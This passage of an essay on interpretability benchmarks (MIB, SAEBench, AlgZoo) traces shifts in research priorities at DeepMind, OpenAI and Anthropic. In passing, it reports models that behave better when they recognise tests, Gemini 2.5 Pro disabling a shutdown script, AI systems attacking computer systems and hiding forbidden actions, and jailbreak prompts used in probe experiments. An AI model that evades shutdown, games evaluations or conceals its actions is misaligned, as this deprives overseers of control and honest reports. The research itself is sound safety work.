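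Some entrants also had trouble reproducing the published baselines. Mondorf and colleagues could not match them exactly, and advised readers to take the team's results on the public test set "with a grain of salt". Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 2.49 for GPT-2 small on IOI, using what appears to be the same baseline that scores 1.85 in the MIB paper. Newcomers in particular can't easily tell whether a gain comes from their method or from a difference in set-up. The private test avoids some of this problem because one server scores everybody.

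Other interpretability contests, such as the SaTML competition, have been small too.

### What followed the contest

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for the October 2026 workshop in Budapest mentions no new shared task. It announces a special track for papers of up to six pages that repeat established interpretability results and test them more rigorously, such as by using random baselines or new models. The organisers explain that popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and that some well-known findings may hold only for particular datasets or models. They add that such checks are usually hard to publish.

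The workshop also set up a reproducibility challenge. BlackboxNLP asked entrants to choose a published paper and do one or more of the following:

- strengthen the baselines, including trivial ones
- remove parts of the method to find out which parts produce the result
- try other models, tasks or software
- evaluate the method differently, for example by asking people whether it is useful

The organisers welcomed negative results, and named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* among the works that had raised concerns.

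The call doesn't say why the 2025 contest wasn't repeated, so the change is not necessarily a verdict on it. BlackboxNLP's published list of eight organisers for 2026 includes six of the seven from 2025, and four of the eight are MIB authors. The organisers may have decided that unreliable results were now a bigger problem than a lack of competition. Reproducing a paper may even suit newcomers better than a leaderboard does, because they can start from someone else's code and a narrow question, and don't have to beat anyone.

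The MIB leaderboard stayed open after the contest and was still attracting entries in 2026, when Arora and colleagues took first place in the circuit track with Matryoshka Attribution. The leaderboard doesn't include everyone who uses MIB, because anyone can download the training data and one of the two test sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, ran their method once on the public test set, without tuning. People who use MIB this way work on the same problem and are scored the same way, but no one independently checks whether they looked at their test scores and adjusted their method before publishing.

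### Papers that use the benchmarks

Researchers have used MIB in more papers than the contest produced. One that had no interest in ranking methods is *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which asks whether circuits explain a model's errors as well as its correct answers. It sorts MIB's questions by whether the model gets them right. For Llama on the hard ARC set, that gives 464 right answers and 122 wrong ones among the public test questions. These are seven papers from 2026 that ran experiments with parts of MIB:

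| Paper | Month | What it took from MIB | What it added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | January | circuit track, Llama only | a new attribution method |
| *Circuit Fingerprints* | February | IOI and MCQA prompts, CPR and CMD | two models from outside MIB |
| Arora and colleagues | September | circuit track | four grammar tasks and three new ways to divide the model |
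| *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* | September | science and subtraction questions, scores | separate results for right and wrong answers |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | October | all 12 combinations of model and task | scores for the damage when a circuit is patched |
| *Parasite Features* | November | carry variable in Llama | a test for invented connections |
| *Programmable Semantic Interventions* | November | causal-variable tasks and models | a random baseline |

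Seven is a minimum, but it shows that people kept using MIB after its contest ended and adapted it to questions its makers did not ask. *Circuit Fingerprints*, for instance, uses MIB's scores to support a claim about how the vectors for answer tokens reflect a circuit, and explicitly doesn't try to beat existing methods. MIB has also given critics something specific to examine. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which studies how training objectives can inflate the apparent effect of an intervention, discusses MIB's baselines and the gains reported in the 2025 contest.

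The table also suggests how a shared test saves work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* takes its results for competing methods from the original MIB paper, so its team did not have to rerun every older method. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* gives its method the same number of dimensions as MIB's official DAS baseline, which makes the comparison fairer. It also follows MIB in reporting most results from a single random seed. In the one experiment the team ran three times, the results varied by about 0.9 percentage points either way, so using a single seed may do little harm there.

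Researchers have also reused InterpBench. Khan and colleagues used it for AgenticInterpBench, Geng and colleagues for their test of faithfulness scores, and Tan and colleagues for their predictor.

SAEBench may reach more researchers than either. Chanin calls it the "de-facto standard" for evaluating SAEs. He says researchers propose a small change to an SAE's design, use SAEBench scores to argue that it helps, and then build on whichever version scored best. If he's right, SAEBench affects everyday decisions without any contest or deadline. But this is the judgement of one of its co-authors, who offers it as a reason to audit the suite rather than as a measure of how many people use it.

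SAEBench also has at least one rival SAE benchmark, CE-Bench, which Alex Gulko, Yusen Peng and Sachin Kumar introduced in the BlackboxNLP 2025 proceedings.

None of these examples shows that the benchmarks brought new researchers to interpretability. Establishing that would require checking whether the authors had published on the subject before.

### Who built and paid for the tests

Most of the people who built MIB already worked on the problem. Mueller and colleagues list ten institutions and two independent researchers, but 12 of the 23 authors were at the Technion or Northeastern University. Rohan Gupta and Iván Arcuschin had built InterpBench, and Jing Huang had led RAVEL.

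Some of the people who built MIB were also behind its leading baselines. Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov had developed EAP-IG-inputs with Sandro Pezzelle, and Atticus Geiger had led the work on DAS. The people who know the methods best are the obvious ones to build a test, so this overlap isn't evidence of bias, but it does mean that MIB began as an agreement among insiders. The leaderboard also depended on a small group. In 2025, mib-bench's *leaderboard* on Hugging Face listed five contributors to its code.

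The money came from public and private sources. Arad and colleagues acknowledge support from the Azrieli Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Google, the European Union and the Dutch Research Council for their report on the contest. The Azrieli Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the same EU grant also supported the Technion entry. The Munich group acknowledges support from the European Research Council and the German research foundation DFG for its circuit entry.

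These grants supported researchers and their projects, not participation in a contest. DARPA could offer research money along with its shared problems, so groups had a financial reason to work on them, whereas MIB's organisers could offer only recognition.

### Growth before the benchmarks

Interpretability was growing before MIB or SAEBench existed. A 2022 survey by Räuker and colleagues covered over 300 works. The BlackboxNLP workshop has run every year since 2018, and in 2024 ICML, a large machine learning conference, hosted a workshop specifically on mechanistic interpretability.

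The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop received 99 submissions and accepted 57 contributions, of which only three were shared-task papers. Some researchers with a close interest in circuits contributed other work. One accepted abstract was about speeding up circuit discovery, and another paper introduced Circuit-Tracer, a library for finding circuits made of features. One year's submission count can't show whether growth sped up after MIB appeared, and most of the submissions would probably have come in without it.

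Growth in the field may also have led to shared tests. Mueller and colleagues say they built MIB because new methods were "proliferating quickly" and were hard to compare, so an increase in papers afterwards could be the same trend continuing. Newcomers in 2026 also found it easier to start because they had better software, more published SAEs and AI agents that could run experiments for them. The seven papers that used MIB might have existed anyway, with tests that each team designed for itself.

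A better comparison would measure how the share of first-time authors changed after 2025 in circuit search, which got the MIB benchmark that year, and in a branch of interpretability without a shared test. This would still be rough, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for topics that are already attracting people.

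## Did the tests narrow research to what can be scored?

A benchmark can change what the people already in a field work on. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this in the MIB paper, calling a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". They built MIB on the claim that researchers should be able to locate a specific concept or the mechanism behind a task in a model, and confirm the location by intervening. Many interpretability projects depend on that step. But some researchers want to know other things, such as why a model misled a user, and MIB's leaderboard doesn't score such findings.

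### What the tests leave out

To score a circuit, MIB compares the logits of two possible answers and replaces activations with values from a second, paired input. This works when the answers are "Mary" and "John", or A and D. It is hard to apply to a model that reasons for three pages and then reports a test result it made up. That behaviour can't be reduced to a single token, and no obvious second input differs in only one respect. The model also picks each token partly at random, and gradients can't pass through that choice. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this often breaks the standard techniques.

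Even a few worked examples in a prompt make it hard to separate how a model does the task from how it learns from the examples. Mueller and colleagues therefore use prompts without any, and note that many interpretability studies do the same.

MIB's circuit track scores entrants only on where they locate a computation. Two entrants could submit the same attention heads with opposite accounts of what those heads do and get the same score. The causal-variable track tests what a part of the model represents, but only for variables that Mueller and colleagues chose in advance.

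The benchmarks also use small models. MIB's largest has 8 billion parameters, and InterpBench's are tiny. Nanda, Engels and colleagues argue that the behaviours that matter most today involve large models that work in complicated environments, use tools and reason at length, and that most interpretability techniques work poorly in these settings.

The best-documented case of researchers chasing a score concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nanda, Engels and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and compared designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team wanted to know whether SAEs could turn any activation into something a person can read. Looking back, they feel they learned little about that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential 2023 SAE paper. They could reduce the reconstruction error,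 but they didn't know how low it had to be or what a lower error would let anyone do.

A later result suggests that the worry was justified. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

### Did the benchmarks start it?

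Most of these limits are older than the benchmarks. The 2022 IOI study used one-word answers, replacement values from other sentences, and GPT-2 small. Casper had criticized the choice of tasks by 2023. MIB, released in 2025, used an earlier format that existing methods could already handle.

The SAE work also began without a shared benchmark. SAEBench came later, in response to the habit of judging designs by reconstruction. The DeepMind team regrets not having a better test during that year.

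Still, researchers find it harder to drop a habit once a leaderboard rewards it. Nikankin and colleagues used a separate recipe for each of MIB's two scores, and the method that took first place on CPR produces circuits that overshoot the full model several times over. If Chanin is right that SAE designers make small changes and keep whichever version scores best on SAEBench, that benchmark has the same effect on everyday work. These cases show researchers fitting their methods to a score, but they don't show anyone giving up a different question to do so.

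Mueller and colleagues included two neglected tasks among MIB's four to reduce the risk of "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". They describe their work on the ARC science questions as the first mechanistic study of how language models answer them. MIB widened the range of tasks, though all four still have short answers.

Unlike MIB, some benchmarks reward more than location. FIND and AgenticInterpBench score explanations, and auditing games score whether an investigator discovers something. However, the benchmarks that score explanations mostly use artificial functions or very small transformers, where explanations are easiest to check.

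MIB also probably had too few users to redirect the field, since few people entered its 2025 contest. SAEBench seems to have more users, so it is more likely to have redirected research, but only among people who design SAEs.

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the company Goodfire, thinks researchers went wrong much earlier. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes two approaches. In one, researchers study a network's own neurons and how they connect. In the other, they try to extract a hypothesised list of features, designing increasingly sophisticated reconstruction objectives and usually ignoring the original network. The field began with the first approach but resorted to the second because neurons that respond to several unrelated things made networks look tangled.

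Cammarata now thinks that this evidence misled people, including him. He thinks flaws in InceptionV1's architecture made its late layers confusing, and that weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. With later, ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change to the model's size or training data, he finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, SAE designers were competing to untangle networks that didn't need it. By his account, though, they did so because of a theory about superposition, and benchmarks played no part. In an early MIB result that fits his view, SAE features did no better than a model's raw dimensions.

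### Google DeepMind's negative results

The large research groups publish their reasons for changing direction, which gives more direct evidence of whether benchmarks influenced them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the experiments they had run before the team made SAE research a lower priority.

The team had no list of true features to check an SAE against, so they looked for a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability and that might give SAEs an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests. A classifier that uses only a few latents should be less likely to pick up accidental cues, so they expected it to handle unfamiliar prompts better than a linear probe on all the raw activations.

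They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma-2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the harmful prompts contained *jailbreaks*, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request that it would normally refuse, and the test prompts used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful. One kind, for example, quoted a dangerous request and only asked how many words it had. The results were bad for SAEs:

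- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A classifier with a single latent could not even fit the training data.
- A classifier with about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training and clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.
- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had probably thrown away some of the relevant information.

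The linear probe did benefit from the SAE, which the team had used to find and remove differences in format between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect brackets. The team thinks it could have found these differences without an SAE, given more time.

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening, but wrote that it was not enough by itself to make them change course. They also cited negative results from other projects, including the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, work on unlearning, and AxBench, where simple methods had beaten SAEs at steering. A shared benchmark was therefore one of their stated reasons for the change. The evidence is less independent than this list suggests, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked with Smith and also co-wrote the probing study.

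The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. They advised anyone still working on SAEs to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They considered Matryoshka SAEs an encouraging sign. They also criticised the usual way of computing automated interpretability scores, which averages over latents regardless of how often they fire. An SAE can score well on that average even if the latents that are active most of the time make no sense, so the team tried weighting each latent by how often it fires.

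Here, comparisons on shared tasks led researchers away from SAEs, a popular method. That narrows the range of methods, but a field should drop methods that perform worse than simpler ones. It would be a problem if SAEs were never likely to help with those tasks, and Smith and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs best.

### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on the DeepMind team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. Arthur Conmy, co-creator of ACDC, was one of the paper's eight authors.

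The team gives several reasons for its new approach. It had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. SAEs still left large errors, and backup components made it hard to get clean results from patching. Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as detecting when someone is testing them. The team considers its strongest argument to be that the approach seems to work.

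Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better. (Nanda, Engels and colleagues mention, but doubt, the possibility that the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of it.)

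The team wants every project to have a *proxy task* instead of aiming for complete understanding. A proxy task is an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards a real goal, and it can be as simple as predicting that a certain change to a prompt will stop a certain behaviour. The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. They rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

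Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn against treating a proxy task as a benchmark to optimise blindly. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss real deception. Researchers should therefore keep checking whether the proxy tracks the goal, and replace it if it doesn't.

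They are also wary of toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and models with planted behaviours, because results on these may not generalise. They accept such projects, including auditing games, if the projects have a convincing link to a real goal. By that standard, much of the material in the circuit benchmarks would need a better justification than its long use in the field.

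Some readers think the pragmatic approach is itself too narrow. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that interpretability methods take extra effort but have to compete with methods that don't look inside the model. Only work that beats those other methods then continues, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. One commenter on the DeepMind essay argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse work if they had tried.

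Nanda, Engels and colleagues partly agree. They write that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and that their own team disagrees about how many. But they expect researchers to do too much of this work anyway because it is enjoyable. They also describe a project, supervised by Lindsey, that supports their critics. The researchers began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent that character. They only then moved to objective tests, such as whether the direction could make the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, and the DeepMind team says he thinks this project might have made no progress if it had started with proxy tasks.

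This is one project at a company where researchers can study new models before anyone else, which makes it easier to find something interesting by chance. Still, it suggests that the timing of a test matters, because researchers can use a score to check a finding without using it to guide their search.

### Gao's reply

Four days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended complete understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that this was his personal opinion. He argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. He compares this to using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, instead of adding print statements to a program one at a time.

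Gao wants stricter scores, not fewer of them. He proposes two kinds:

- *For features:* write an explanation of when a feature activates, predict its activations from the explanation alone, put the predictions into the model in place of the real values, and check whether the model still performs as well.
- *For circuits:* apply *causal scrubbing*, which replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the difference shouldn't matter, and check whether performance holds up.

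According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can think of. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and they have little reason to move to stronger ones, because work of the same quality would look no more impressive than earlier circuits on a harder test, and might look less impressive. He thinks the field has to solve this socially, by giving more credit for rigour.

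If he is right, researchers narrow their work by choosing measures on which they can already show progress, and this can happen even without a leaderboard. MIB might even help, since a team can't choose an easier ablation for itself. But a leaderboard on which every entry scored zero would attract nobody, so organisers also have a reason to avoid the strictest tests.

Gao's evidence that ambitious work is advancing is his team's research on *circuit sparsity*, which trains language models to use few connections. The 26 attention heads in the IOI circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In the sparse models, his team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test is also slightly stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used, because they replace everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text instead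 of over similar sentences.

Gao admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team built new models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing one. He guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. A commenter on his essay doubted the larger goal, arguing that no person could keep all the detail of an AI system in mind. The commenter also argued that backup and negative heads make even a good approximate explanation hard to defend.

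Gao and the DeepMind team (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) disagree less about measurement than their papers' titles suggest. Both want tests that can prove a researcher wrong, and both accept that any test will turn out to have flaws. They disagree about what to test. Gao would score how completely an explanation accounts for the model, while the DeepMind team would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by what people can do with it.

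### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had also aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey first gives reasons that concern the models. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output and written reasoning may miss more problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic needs people who can investigate what a model was "thinking" in such cases and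 explain the cause publicly. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. None of these reasons is a result on a shared interpretability benchmark.

The team still tests its tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool made of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than agents with baseline tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

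The two models learn by reducing reconstruction error, the same quantity that had misled SAE designers. The team also measured whether the descriptions became more informative during training, and used other methods to check what the tool suggested about Claude Opus 4.6.

### Cause and coincidence

Smith and colleagues give results from AxBench and similar comparisons as a reason Google DeepMind put less effort into SAEs. The evidence does not show that benchmarks pushed the large groups away from trying to understand networks completely, although the dates are consistent with that.

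There is little sign that benchmarks caused the wider retreat from complete reverse-engineering. Smith and colleagues published a month before MIB appeared, so MIB can't explain the first step in that retreat. MIB presented its results as a sign of real progress in the field, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite later that year. Both companies had a more obvious reason to change, because their newest models were behaving in worrying ways and their interpretability teams were among the few people who could examine the models' internals.

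The stated reasons may be incomplete. Nanda, Engels and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, but outsiders can't check this. Benchmarks may also have influenced them indirectly, by making it normal to ask whether a method beats a simple baseline. And these companies may not be representative of the field. A university group without access to frontier models has fewer alternatives to small models and public datasets, so a leaderboard might shape its choices more, though the essays contain no evidence either way.

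### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment (unrelated to the ARC science questions in MIB), published a challenge for people who still want complete understanding. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a set of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that the Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest they studied seriously has 432, and they failed to understand it fully.

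Hilton thinks ambitious researchers have put too much work into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. He suspects that one reason is confusion about what an explanation is. Olah and colleagues described the same confusion in 2020, so if Hilton is right, it is another cause of neglect that predates the benchmarks.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, one at a time, and has to say which position held the second-largest. It keeps a list $h$ of 16 internal values, which it updates with each new number $x_t$:

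$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hi} x_t + W^{hh} h_{t-1})$$

After the last number, the network computes a score for each of the ten positions as $W^{oh} h_{10}$. The three matrices have 16, 256 and 160 entries, 432 in total. The network would fit on a page and anyone could look up every weight, so neither size nor access explains the difficulty.

The Center's criterion for explaining a network is also unusual. A researcher has to produce a *mechanistic estimate* of how well the network performs by reasoning from its weights and structure instead of running it on examples. A crude estimate for the network above would be 10%, because it chooses among ten positions. A better one would use the weights to work out when the network goes wrong. The Center judges these estimates in two ways.

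The first is to compare the estimate with random sampling, given the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. If a network is right 95% of the time, running it on $N$ random inputs gives an estimate with a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{N}}$$

For 1,000 inputs that is about 0.7 percentage points, and a network this small can process 1,000 inputs almost instantly. Hilton would consider it a major research breakthrough if someone matched sampling on the 432-parameter network. One reason to look for an alternative is that sampling works badly for very rare events. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million samples will probably contain no failures, but an estimate based on the model's structure might still reveal the risk.

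The second way is *surprise accounting*, which the Center uses to define full understanding. It measures surprise in bits, where an event with a probability of 1 in $2^n$ counts as $n$ bits. Suppose a network gets 20 out of 20 yes-or-no questions right. For someone who expected it to guess, that is 20 bits of surprise. A researcher then works out that the network must get all 20 right if two particular weights match, and finds that they do. If the chance of such a match was 1 in 64, finding it adds 6 bits of surprise, but the perfect score no longer adds any, so the explanation has reduced the total from 20 bits to 6.

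A researcher fully understands the network when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. If training had meant picking the best of 64 random networks, the optimisation would be 6 bits, and the explanation in the example would be complete.

This avoids two of the problems with circuit benchmarks. Researchers don't need to know the correct circuit, because they can measure a network's real accuracy by running it on enough inputs. They also get no credit for identifying the important components without showing how those components produce the result.

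AlgZoo narrows the problem in other ways. Its networks are even less like a modern language model than GPT-2 small is, and the DeepMind team distrusts this kind of setting. Hilton replies that people probably have to find a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand models with billions. That seems reasonable, though a technique that works on a few hundred parameters could still be useless on billions. A method could also estimate a network's performance accurately without describing the network in a way a person could follow, which is what many people who study circuits hoped for.
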